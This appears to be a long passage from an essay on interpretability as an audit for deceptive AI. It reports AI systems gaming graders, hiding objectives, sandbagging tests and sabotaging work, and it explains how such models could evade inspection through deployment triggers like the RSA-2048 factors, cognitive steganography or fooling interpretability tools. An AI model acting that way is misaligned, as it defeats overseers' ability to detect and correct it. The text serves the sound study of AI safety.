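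Filan wanted developers to inspect a system before deployment because he didn't expect simulations to be good enough. It is hard to simulate every situation a system might face as CEO of Amazon, and harder still when the rest of the world learns from the system's behavior and tries to exploit it. He wanted the inspection to determine whether the system has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. He assumed that if this were simple to check, developers would check it and would not deploy a system that failed, since a catastrophe would usually be bad for them too.

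Filan did more than Olah to work out what auditors should look for. Auditors would need a theory of agents to identify which structures in a network amount to a goal or a belief. A common definition of an agent is a system whose behavior people can best predict by assuming that it pursues an objective. Filan thought this definition was no use to auditors because it depends on who is predicting and they can apply it only once the system is running. He wanted definitions that auditors could check against the network itself, much as anyone can read a thermometer without knowing how physicists define temperature. He admitted that "optimization" and "belief" had long resisted such definitions. An auditor in 2020 might therefore have had a complete description of a network without knowing whether it contained a dangerous goal.

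Filan also hoped that developers could train networks to be transparent with little loss in performance. One paper he cited describes how to train networks so that small decision trees, which people can easily follow, can represent them. Shah was not impressed by its results. On the hardest task, recognizing certain consonants in recorded speech, an ordinary network scored about 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the tree scored about 0.75. Filan agreed that the method didn't work very well, but pointed out that the paper was the first of its kind.

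### What it would cost

Shah supported the research but thought mechanistic transparency was too demanding a goal for advanced systems, mainly because of its cost. He wrote that human labor already accounted for more than 99 percent of the cost of a mechanistically understood image classifier, since Olah's group had spent years on a single one.

When Filan questioned the figures, Shah worked out an estimate. Training a classifier on ImageNet cost about \$50. He guessed that researchers had spent around 10 person-years on understanding one, which at \$250,000 a year comes to \$2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. He added that this ratio might be too high because the \$50 left out other training costs. Including the researchers' time spent on training would at most halve the ratio, including the trial runs used to find good settings would at most halve it again, and including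 data collection might cut it by a factor of 10. With all three adjustments, understanding the network would still cost more than 1,000 times as much as training it.

Filan replied that much of the money had gone into learning what to look for, so the next network should cost less. He also argued that training gets expensive quickly as networks grow. In a then-recent study of language models, the loss fell with training cost $C$ roughly as $C^{-0.05}$ and with the number of weights $N$ roughly as $N^{-0.08}$. If the two have to keep pace, which Filan said was not at all obvious, then

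$$C^{-0.05} \propto N^{-0.08} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad C \propto N^{1.6}$$

If the effort of understanding a network grows in proportion to the number of its weights, that effort becomes a smaller share of the total as networks grow. Shah found the estimate reasonable but doubted that the effort would grow so slowly.

Even on Filan's terms, understanding a large network would cost far more than training it. A training run a million times as expensive as Shah's would cost \$50 million and produce a network with about 5,600 times as many weights. If the cost of understanding rose by the same factor, it would reach about \$14 billion, around 280 times the cost of training. To make mechanistic audits affordable, researchers would have to become far more efficient or hand most of the work to machines. Filan opposed using a machine learning system to interpret a network unless people had already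 made that system transparent and checked it. AI models can now decode some small networks in minutes, which makes Shah's labor costs look dated, but auditors who rely on these models haven't met Filan's condition.

The two also disagreed about whether the goal makes sense for a complicated machine. Shah said that despite his training in computer science, he didn't understand mechanistically how a laptop works. Filan answered that no single person has to. A laptop's makers understand its subsystems and how they fit together, and he wanted developers to understand their networks in the same way. Shah gave up the example, but thought a trained network was more like a laptop that had fallen out of the sky before anyone had built one. He pointed out that programmers understand the code they write and still produce bugs. Filan answered that developers could retrain each module of a network to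 fit their description of it more closely. He hoped the remaining errors would then be unrelated to one another, and would make the system work less well without making it catastrophic.

Filan had his own doubts about Olah's plan. In a later review, in the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he agreed that auditing was a good reason to work on interpretability, but he did not expect inspecting every neuron and weight by hand to scale. He noted that neuroscientists have trouble recovering human concepts from the wiring of a brain, even though humans understand those concepts easily. He thought the public evidence could not convince anyone who did not also trust the judgment of the optimistic researchers.

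### Whether the finished model is too late

Shah supported his second objection with a remark by Hubinger, who had written that "you've already lost" if the task is to take any model someone hands over and decide whether it is deceptive. Developers should instead design a training process that avoids producing deceptive models. Hubinger had also written the fullest account of Olah's case for auditing, but the two positions are compatible because Olah had excluded models that try to deceive the tools.

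Shah listed several other ways to prevent a catastrophe, including laws against building powerful systems, more cautious researchers, safety benchmarks, and alignment methods that produce safe systems from the start. He found all of them more plausible than a scenario in which developers understand a dangerous system mechanistically, notice the danger and decide not to deploy it.

Filan answered that he imagined auditors inspecting a network that somebody had built by following a theory of how to make an aligned system, rather than an arbitrary network. The inspection would check whether the attempt had worked. In terms of the table above, following the theory lowers $p$, the share of bad models, and the inspection only has to catch the bad models that remain. But he didn't see how transparency could help with Shah's alternatives if it was as hard to achieve as Shah expected. Shah replied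 with three examples. A law could require transparency for systems above a certain size. Researchers could deliberately train a small deceptive model and show its deception from the inside, which would persuade people who might dismiss strange behavior as a bug. A safety test could train a model in a small environment and check whether it had learned some forbidden kind of reasoning. Filan accepted all of these except the law. He thought that if transparency barely worked or was extremely expensive, such a law would be worse than other laws against building powerful systems.

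Filan's answer is good for wrong proxies and ordinary mistakes. It is less convincing for deception, where the inspection has to be reliable enough to show that the theory failed even though the model may be acting to hide the failure.

### Whether some transparency makes a system more secure

Ben Pace, who helped run the Alignment Forum, raised a different problem in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*. He accepted that better understanding makes systems more useful. But a faulty AI system may look for ways around its makers, like a badly built bridge that searches for its own weak points, hides them, and waits for a chance to collapse. He argued that a little more transparency may add no security against such a system.

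His example is a prison where the inmates do maintenance work. The guards can see what happens in office block 17, so they reward good work there and punish any plotting. The work in block 17 improves, but escape is no harder, because the inmates dig their tunnel in block 18. People can already print every weight in a neural network, but they can't rule out the equivalent of a tunnel in any part they can't interpret. In the comments on *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Pace added that translating the network into readable code would not settle the matter either, since it is very hard to secure a codebase that nobody designed to be secure.

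Shah replied that developers should not put themselves in the position of the guards. He saw trying to secure a hostile system much more powerful than its makers as a last resort, and thought it better to build systems whose goal is to help, or to keep them from becoming too powerful. Inspection would then serve to detect a hostile system before it became powerful. At that stage nothing would be working against the detector, but the detector would need a very low failure rate, because any hostile system it missed could become an adversary that is hard to correct. Shah added that his whole reply assumed AI would improve gradually, and that he would be much less optimistic if he expected a sudden jump.

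The disagreement is mostly about timing. In the prison analogy, the inmates already want to escape, so watching one more building achieves little. If inspection starts before a model has learned to evade it, each additional part of the network that inspectors can understand brings its full benefit. This supports Olah's preference for auditing throughout development. It also makes a clean result late in training weaker evidence of safety than the same result early on, at least for a model that might have learned about its inspectors in the meantime.

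### Training on what inspection shows

So far the inspector has only accepted or rejected finished models. The proposal in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* goes further by feeding the results of inspection back into training. Let $L_{\text{task}}$ be the usual loss, which depends on the answers, and let $U$ measure how bad the network's reasoning looks in an interpretability tool. Training could then minimize

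$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda U$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the reasoning counts. People could supply $U$ by rating what they see, or a program could calculate it. Take the shark detector that also responds to baseballs. A developer might penalize the network whenever attribution shows baseball stitching contributing to "great white shark". This could correct the flaw even if no photograph in the training set ever put a baseball next to a whale.

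The model could still learn to fool the interface. Olah, Satyanarayan and their co-authors noted that people had discussed related ideas as "cognitive steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The model doesn't need to intend this, because gradient descent lowers $U$ by whatever route is easiest. The model could stop using the stitching, or keep using it through neurons that the tool reads badly. The buzzsaw detection that survived editing in the CoinRun agent and the misleading visualizations that Geirhos's team deliberately produced suggest that such routes exist.

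Discarding bad models also selects for flaws that the tool can't see, as the example of the deceptive models showed, but much more weakly than training on $U$ does. A developer who trains two or three models uses the tool for only two or three choices, whereas including $U$ in the loss lets the tool influence every weight at every step of training. After that training, a low $U$ is also poor evidence that the network is sound, because the network was trained to make it low. A developer who wants to train with interpretability tools and still have a reliable audit would have to reserve some tools for the audit.

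*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organization FAR AI, considers several safety methods that use a helper system to train or check a main system, and rates the risk that the main system will learn to exploit the helper's mistakes. It rates the risk as high when the main system trains on a learned reward model, a helper that scores its answers. For auditing tools, including transparency tools, it rates the risk as low to medium, because the main system has less ability and less incentive to exploit them. The article acknowledges that the ratings are subjective, but they are consistent with the idea that training against a helper is riskier than checking with it.

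The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still shares the hope behind the 2018 proposal. It aims to build a tool for checking whether a model's outputs look good "for the right reasons", but has not yet done so. If its research works out, developers could describe a model's algorithms during training, flag deceptive alignment, and train against the flags.

### Relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger worked out the most detailed plan of this kind in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), building on Christiano's ideas. He wanted a training process that keeps deceptive models from arising, so that nobody would have to recognize one afterwards. The model has to behave acceptably everywhere, but it doesn't have to perform well, since honest mistakes and doing nothing both count as acceptable.

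Good behavior in training says surprisingly little about this. Hubinger considered a model that has some fixed but unknown chance of misbehaving at each step, independently of what happened before. Suppose that all chances are equally likely beforehand, and that the model has behaved acceptably for $n$ steps of training. The probability that it misbehaves at least once in $m$ steps of deployment is then

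$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After a million good steps, the risk of a bad one is about 0.1 percent over the next thousand steps and about 50 percent over the next million. This is a favorable case, because the model isn't searching for differences between training and deployment.

A deceptive model would look for signs that it has been deployed. Hubinger's example, taken from Christiano, is the factors of RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. Nobody knew the two primes in 2019, but they may well become public one day, and they are easy to check by multiplying. A model could behave perfectly until it sees them. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary has to produce an input that makes the model misbehave. Here it would have to factor RSA-2048, which it could not do, so the model would pass every test. Today's date would be a simpler signal.

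The relaxation is that the adversary only has to describe such an input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a description, or pseudo-input, that anyone can write down. An overseer then estimates two things: how likely it is that an input $x$ in deployment fits the description $\alpha$, and how likely the model is to misbehave if it does. The adversary searches for the description with the largest product,

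$$\max_{\alpha}\; P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\; P\big(\text{unacceptable} \mid \alpha(x)\big)$$

and training penalizes the model by that amount. If there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the factors turn up, and the overseer is 90 percent sure that the model would then misbehave, the penalty is 0.0009. For a model that handles many thousands of inputs, this is far from negligible.

The overseer can't run the model on an input that nobody can construct, so it has to estimate the second probability by inspecting the network's internals. In Hubinger's plan, the overseer is an amplified version of the model, for instance a person who can consult it. A bad model would then be helping to oversee itself, so he suggested using an older version that people already trust. If the overseer found something wrong, it could search back through saved versions for the point where the problem entered, and training would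 restart from just before it. Developers would lose only the recent part of a training run, and the bad model would have less time to learn how to fool its overseer.

Hubinger also reversed the burden of proof. The overseer should be uncertain about any model by default, and become confident only if the model is transparent enough that the overseer would have seen any problem. An opaque model therefore gets a penalty even if nobody can find anything wrong with it. This is a clear improvement on an audit that passes whatever looks normal, and it partly answers Pace's objection, because any part of the network that the overseer can't inspect counts against the model.

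It also makes the plan very demanding, because there has to be a model that performs well, that training can find without much extra difficulty, and whose good behavior an overseer can verify with high confidence. Hubinger thought this was the most critical condition and concluded that the approach was unlikely to work without a suitable transparency method. The overseer would need to know what the model believes about the world, what most affects its decisions, how it would act in situations that nobody can create, and what it is optimizing for, if anything. He expected developers to need a combination of tools for inspecting trained models, training that rewards transparency, and architectures that are easier to read. He cited activation atlases as an early example of a way to read a model's knowledge of the world, but said it was unclear how far such techniques would scale to more powerful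 systems.

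## The auditing game and its successors

Auditing only helps if inspection catches a large share of bad models. An ordinary inspection can't measure that share, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. The auditing game gets around this by having someone plant the flaw.

### The game of 2019

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes the Clarity team's version of the auditing game. One researcher alters a trained network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher gets only the altered network and has to work out exactly what changed. The second researcher can use interpretability tools but can't look at images that the network gets wrong.

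The game has to rule out photographs of a dog and a cat labeled "rifle", because anyone who saw one would have most of the answer without looking inside the network. This rule also imitates the situation that worries safety researchers, in which the input that triggers a flaw hasn't come up yet. The rifle example is harder than it looks, because the altered network may still recognize a dog or a cat when either appears alone, so an auditor who checked one feature at a time might find nothing wrong.

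The auditing game shows how often auditors fail, which the lucky finds in the atlases did not. An overlooked flaw counts as a loss, so researchers can compare tools by how often auditors win with them. Olah hoped that tools that reliably helped auditors beat an opponent would also catch alignment problems more reliably. But Hubinger's post doesn't report how many games the Clarity team played or won, so it gives no evidence that audits work.

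### What a winning record would prove

Suppose that auditors miss a share $m$ of flaws and that the games are independent. They then find all the flaws in $n$ games with probability $(1-m)^n$. A high miss rate makes a long winning streak unlikely, so a streak puts a limit on $m$. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

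| Games played, all won | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For long streaks the bound is close to $3/n$. Auditors who win 20 games in a row could still be missing one flaw in seven. If they lost one of the 20 games, the bound would rise to about 22 percent. They would need 29 straight wins to support the claim that an inspection catches 90 percent of bad models, as in the more hopeful of the earlier examples.

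The bound also applies only to flaws like the ones in the games. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because a person thought of them and can usually describe them in a sentence. Nobody would have thought of planting a natural flaw like the shark detector's response to baseballs. The attacker also tends to add flaws through brief extra training, which may leave a concentrated trace in the network.

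Planted flaws can also be harder to find than accidental ones, because an attacker tries to hide them. But a deceptive model might hide its goal better than any human attacker could, and even a perfect record against human attackers wouldn't rule that out. Players of the 2019 game also know there is a flaw to find. In a real audit there may be none, and the auditor has to decide when to stop looking.

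### A version for language models

*Automating Auditing* (Hubinger, 2021) adapted the game to language models and added a judge. The judge specifies how the model should behave, which can be as simple as completing text the way an average person on the internet would. The attacker alters a model so that it breaks this specification as badly as possible without the auditor noticing. The auditor then describes what is wrong, and the judge, who knows what the attacker did, scores the description.

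The auditor sees the model's internals but not its training data or the original model. Hubinger preferred to let the auditor also run the model on any input, because he wanted the game to test whether interpretability tools are useful even when ordinary testing is allowed. The attacker therefore has to plant a flaw that ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal. If that were too difficult, the auditor could be limited to testing the model on text from one website, such as Reddit, while the attacker planted a flaw that appears only on other text.

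His imagined games show how the scoring would work. In one, the attacker trains a model further on false facts about capital cities. The auditor finds this by examining the knowledge stored in the model and gets a high score. In another, the attacker trains the model further on media from one side of the political spectrum. The auditor reports only that the model talks about politics too much, and gets a medium-low score for missing the bias.

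In a third game, the attacker tries to remove everything a model knows about transformers. The auditor finds that the model still knows how they work and has lost only the word for them. The judge gives the auditor a high score because the attacker had misdescribed the flaw, which shows that the supposedly known answer can be wrong even when the flaw is planted.

Hubinger liked the game because it tests what he called worst-case transparency, or how well people understand everything about a model. Researchers had designed most tools for the best case, understanding some part of a model very well, as the *Distill* group did with curve detectors. He also wanted to automate the auditor. One could do this by training a language model on many altered models, each paired with a correct description of its flaw. He expected the first automated auditors to be much worse than people.

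### Planted flaws in image classifiers

In the first tests with planted flaws on image models, the tools performed poorly. *Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether visualization methods give different results for normal models and for models with abnormal training. The methods detected starkly abnormal models but struggled with subtler problems. They also often failed to identify the images that cause the abnormal behavior, such as those with a misleading cue.

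Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, came closer to the original game. They trained an ImageNet classifier to contain 12 trojans, which are hidden associations between a trigger and a wrong label. A smiley emoji anywhere in an image made the network label it "bullfrog", and a fork in the scene often led to the label "cicada". Other trojans responded to the style of the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin. The team planted each trojan by altering or relabeling a small share of the training images, about 1 in 3,000 for the emoji. Accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

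The team first tested 16 attribution methods and made the task easy by giving them images that contained the trigger. An auditor in the 2019 game wouldn't have had those images. Most methods still struggled to highlight the trigger better than a simple edge detector.

The team then tested nine methods that generate pictures from the network. For each method, 100 people looked at its pictures and tried to choose the right trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. No method let people choose correctly more than half the time, and none worked in general for the style trojans.

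These results are particularly bad for the *Distill* approach. Feature visualization in its 2017 form showed no convincing success. The team also visualized the inner neurons that most raised the score of the trojan's label, which is roughly what an auditor reading a network neuron by neuron would do. This helped people less than visualizing the output neuron for that label. Casper and colleagues thought that several neurons together usually recognize a trigger, and that visualizations of individual neurons contain a lot of distracting detail.

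Methods that construct images to fool the network did better. One of the team's new methods searches a collection of ordinary pictures for ones that change the network's label for another image when pasted into it. It automatically reproduced some attacks of this kind that people had found by hand. Finding them systematically rather than by luck is real progress, though the method came from research on attacks and not from reading circuits.

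Choosing among eight options is much easier than working out an unknown change from scratch. Casper's team also warned that planted associations tend to be unusually strong, so real flaws may be harder to find. But they tested only 12 trojans and didn't think failing to find them proves a tool useless.

### Hidden goals and deliberate underperformance

By 2025 researchers were playing the game with language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in how its trainers scored answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

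This shows that people can find a hidden objective that a model doesn't reveal when asked, a claim nobody could make in 2019. But all four teams examined the same model, so the result measures how often teams find one particular flaw, not what share of flaws an audit catches. The teams also can't repeat the game with this model, since they now know the answer.

AI auditors don't have this problem, because researchers can start each one fresh. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that solved the same game in 13 percent of attempts. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, but it often stuck to an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent,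 so it may do worse on others. A different agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviors but left many transcripts for a person to review.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game that the auditors clearly lost. A model sandbags when it hides an ability during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five language models, and another had to decide which of them were sandbagging. Two were sandbagging, and the other three performed normally but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives.

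The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. They wrongly flagged all three harmless models as sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. In a further round of up to 80 person-hours, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin flips.

Internal inspection worked somewhat better than reading transcripts. The auditors used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models on many tests, but they also flagged the harmless models' odd habits, so the auditors couldn't tell when to trust them. Sparse autoencoders and other tools looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they already knew the answers.

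Training each model on a single correct answer to a test question worked best. This restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, which made it less useful for diagnosis. A developer could still use it to remove any sandbagging without first detecting it, and so wouldn't have to win the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues caution that the sandbagging they planted may be easier to remove than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

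False alarms were a large part of the auditors' failure. Earlier arithmetic suggested that a modest rate of false alarms does a developer little harm, but a test that rejects three out of three good models gives the developer no way to choose between them. The researchers say that ten models (including those from a practice game) and one team of auditors are too few to estimate how often an audit would succeed.

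### Looking inside compared with asking questions

*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger sample of 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or making up citations about AI safety. Half the models learned their behavior from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents that describe it. Further training made the models less likely to confess. Some were trained only to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and others were also penalized for confessing.

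An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses after each investigation. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right, a fairly lenient standard. With only a normal chat interface, the auditor succeeded 35.5 percent of the time.

The best tools used only the model's behavior. In one, a helper model writes many varied openings, which the altered model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format. The auditor succeeded 58.0 percent of the time with this tool. Two similar tools, which make the model write the user's side of a conversation or begin its answer with chosen words, reached 53.2 and 51.6 percent. These tools may work because the model learned to keep its secret when answering as an assistant, and they make it produce text in some other way.

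The value of tools that read or change activations depended heavily on how the model had been trained:

| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned to hide it | Average effect of internal tools on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Imitation only | Almost none |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | Down 3.5 points |
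| Conversations | Penalties for confessing | Down 3.8 points |

An extra tool can make an audit worse by distracting the auditor. One tool pushes the model's activations in a direction associated with honesty. Models steered this way often confessed to faults they didn't have. The auditor followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One model was skeptical of AI regulation when specific legislation came up. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those topics, and succeeded in 8 of 16. But two of the tools that used only the model's behavior each let the auditor succeed in 15 of 16.

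In another case the autoencoder revealed a good clue that the auditor couldn't use. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the tests' expected answers. The tool showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The gap limits what one can conclude from demonstrations where a tool displays a relevant feature, because the demonstrators usually know what to look for.

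In Anthropic's July 2025 results, interpretability and searching the training data were key to winning the game. The contrast with the other results fits the table, where the usefulness of internal tools changed with the training method. Training data should also count for more than it did under Hubinger's rules. A developer auditing its own model has the data, even if an outside auditor doesn't, and it may be the most direct record of what went wrong.

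These tests may favor behavioral tools. Companies put far more work into making a released model sound friendly than researchers put into a test model. One alignment researcher has argued that a released model's answers may therefore reveal less than a test model's do, while its internals may still be informative. Sheshadri's team raises the opposite problem, that extra training on a narrow behavior leaves an unusually readable trace inside a model. Internal tools may therefore do worse on flaws that develop gradually throughout training. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

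### Audits of models before release

Anthropic has used planted flaws to test its own release procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and prepared two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model. A researcher who normally works on these audits then had two hours to judge the models and classified all five correctly.

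The audit used behavior alone, and nobody had trained the three sabotaging models to hide. The researcher could identify only one of them from the automated agent's report and scores. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when summarizing thousands of them. The researcher caught the other two models by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. By the formula for winning records, three finds out of three are compatible with a miss rate of up to 63 percent. The result is good evidence that the audit can catch open sabotage, but it doesn't show whether the audit would catch a model that hides.

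Audits of real models have also begun to examine the models' internals. The clearest record is in system cards, the reports developers publish on a model's abilities and safety tests. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* credits the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with introducing interpretability audits. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic says it tried sparse autoencoder features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words).

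Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a procedure fairly close to the one Olah had in mind. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. Because it might damage internal systems, the company for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

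Interpretability researchers took part in the card's alignment assessment, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of it. The assessment found that when the model did something it shouldn't, its activations regularly showed signs of rule-breaking, concealment or manipulation, even if its written reasoning did not. Sometimes the model also reasoned internally, but not in writing, about how a grader would score its work. *White-Box Interpretability*, another summary, lists some features the researchers found with a sparse autoencoder, including "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers found no coherent misaligned goals.

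This is the kind of evidence the *Distill* group hoped inspection would provide, because neither the model's answers nor its written reasoning would have revealed it. But a feature's name is an interpretation, with the same weaknesses as the names people gave to neurons in InceptionV1. Finding no misaligned goals is also weaker evidence than it sounds, since nobody knows how often the same methods would miss one.

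Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company judged it the best-aligned model it had trained so far, but warned that the company's methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems.

Interpretability tools have also helped researchers check whether behavioral tests are trustworthy. A model may behave better when it recognizes a test, so researchers can suppress the activations that represent "this is a test" and see what changes. In April 2026 Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that this suppression increased deceptive behavior more than it had in recent earlier models, but the company still released the model.

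In these cases, examining models' internals taught developers more about them but did not lead them to discard any of them. When Anthropic later raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, it cited incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations, rather than anything found in their activations.

Outsiders have also questioned how much confidence these reports justify. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) praises the card as thorough and honest about its limits but argues that some of its conclusions are too confident. Monitoring written reasoning misses whatever a model doesn't write down, and models may recognize tests more often than the card assumes. The evaluators were also mostly AI models from the same family as the one being evaluated, so their agreement may reflect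 shared assumptions.

### How reliable an audit could become

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) explains why he changed his mind. Interpretability tools make errors of their own, and superposition makes it hard to be sure what a model represents, even if the model isn't hiding anything. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can fake its answers much more easily than its thoughts. Nanda agrees that behavior is unreliable evidence, but thinks people who make this argument don't hold interpretability to the same standard.

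He thinks it would be especially hard to prove that a model contains no deceptive circuit, because researchers can't easily tell whether they missed one. He tentatively suggests that a highly reliable safeguard might have a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe. If an audit had to meet that standard alone, auditors would need nearly 3,000 straight wins against flaws that resemble the dangerous ones to demonstrate a miss rate of 0.1 percent, far more than the published games provide.

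Nanda still wants developers to use interpretability, as one imperfect check among several. A check on internals may catch a problem that behavioral tests miss, and it makes deception riskier for the model. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on careers and global problems, he described a goal of identifying most of a model's concepts most of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps. By December his team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cited the work on Claude Sonnet's recognition of tests, where adding a direction to the activations had worked better than more complex methods.

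In the discussion below Nanda's post, a reader doubted that evidence from internals alone would convince other people that a model is deceptive. A company would probably want to see an expensive model do something wrong before giving it up, but a well-hidden deceptive model may not do anything wrong until after release.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) identify a problem with the games themselves. To measure how well a detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith's team argues that researchers don't yet have such examples for the most important kind of deception, strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome.

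Misleading behavior can be planned, or it can be a learned habit. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. A model that learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice probably has a habit rather than a plan. Smith and colleagues say the same of some models from the UK institute that underperform unless a password appears in the prompt. It is also unclear whether a model that plays a deceptive character is deceiving anyone, and a prompt meant to make a model lie may instead change what it believes.

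Even when researchers plant a deception in a model, they can have trouble confirming that the model is deceptive. They can train it on documents that assert something false, but then they have to check that it believes the claim, usually by asking. If they also train the model to hide the belief, asking no longer works. They could instead label a model deceptive when its written reasoning states an intention to deceive, but a detector tested on those cases might recognize only deception that a model writes down.

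For this reason, after 300 wins against models with trained habits, auditors could claim a miss rate below about 1 percent for habits, but they would have no estimate for strategic deception. A detector that works on simple cases might well work on the serious ones too, and Smith's team doesn't argue that it would fail. But until somebody can test it on the serious cases, a developer has little basis for delaying a release when the detector flags a problem, or for going ahead when it doesn't.

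## Microscope AI: learning from a model without letting it act

An audit has to be reliable because a model that passes goes on to act in the world. Microscope AI would lower the stakes by using the model only as a source of knowledge. Researchers would then need interpretability to extract that knowledge, and could also use it to check the model.

### Where the idea came from

Olah described the basic idea in *Visualizing Representations* (2015), years before it had a name. The hidden layers of a network re-describe its input, and Olah noticed that people often find the new description easier to understand than the raw data, so studying a network can teach them about the data as well as the network. He compared this to astronomers using a telescope, who learn something about the telescope from how it magnifies the sky but learn more remarkable things about the stars.

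His main example was a map of Wikipedia. Google researchers had trained a network to predict which words appear in a piece of text, and it gave every English article a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar articles. Olah laid out a random sample of articles on a plane with t-SNE, a program much like UMAP. A large share of them fell into a few groups: sports, music, films, species and science. From this hidden layer, Olah learned that sports takes up more of Wikipedia than he would have guessed, because many athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons have their own articles. He wasn't sure that the map was very useful.

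Olah also looked at networks that give every word a position in a space with a few hundred dimensions. Subtracting the position of "woman" from that of "man" gives a direction, and the words furthest along it were mostly about the military, leadership and sports. Words about childbirth, romance, healthcare and entertainment were in the opposite direction. Nobody had labeled the words, so the pattern came from how people write. He hoped that sociologists could use this, but warned that the results depend on the text and the model.

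Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen went further in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). One of their examples is a tool for designing fonts. It uses a model that learned from more than 50,000 fonts to describe a 4,096-pixel image of a letter with only 40 numbers, $z$. To make a control for boldness, they averaged these numbers over some bold fonts and over some ordinary ones, and took the difference:

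$$v = \bar z_{\text{bold}} - \bar z_{\text{ordinary}} \qquad\qquad z' = z + \alpha v$$

Adding more of $v$ makes a font bolder. If a program simply thickened every stroke, it would soon fill in the enclosed space at the top of a capital A. The font tool moves the crossbar down and thickens the inner edges of the strokes more slowly than the outer ones, so the space stays open. Professional designers often do the same because it makes letters easier to read.

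The model had learned a real principle of design, but Carter and Nielsen had to notice it themselves in the letters the tool produced. They wanted models that would make such principles explicit, and wrote that this was still a long way off. They also warned that a model can learn patterns that hold only in its training data. In some models of faces, adding a "smile" also makes a face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs.

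In "Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence" (2017), Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen used the term "cognitive outsourcing" for the usual view of computers, in which people hand over a problem and get back a solution. They were more interested in computers that give people new concepts to think with. They asked whether someone could discover cubism by exploring a model trained only on earlier paintings, and thought this was beyond the models of 2017 but worth aiming for.

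Neither article is about safety. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* recast learning from a model as an alternative to building agents, and introduced alignment researchers to Cammarata's name for the idea, "microscope AI".

### A microscope and an oracle

Hubinger set out the procedure in his 2020 comparison of safety plans. It has two steps:

1. Train a predictive model on data that people want to understand, and use interpretability tools to verify that it isn't performing any optimization.
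2. Use the tools to find out what the model learned about the data, and let that understanding guide human decisions.

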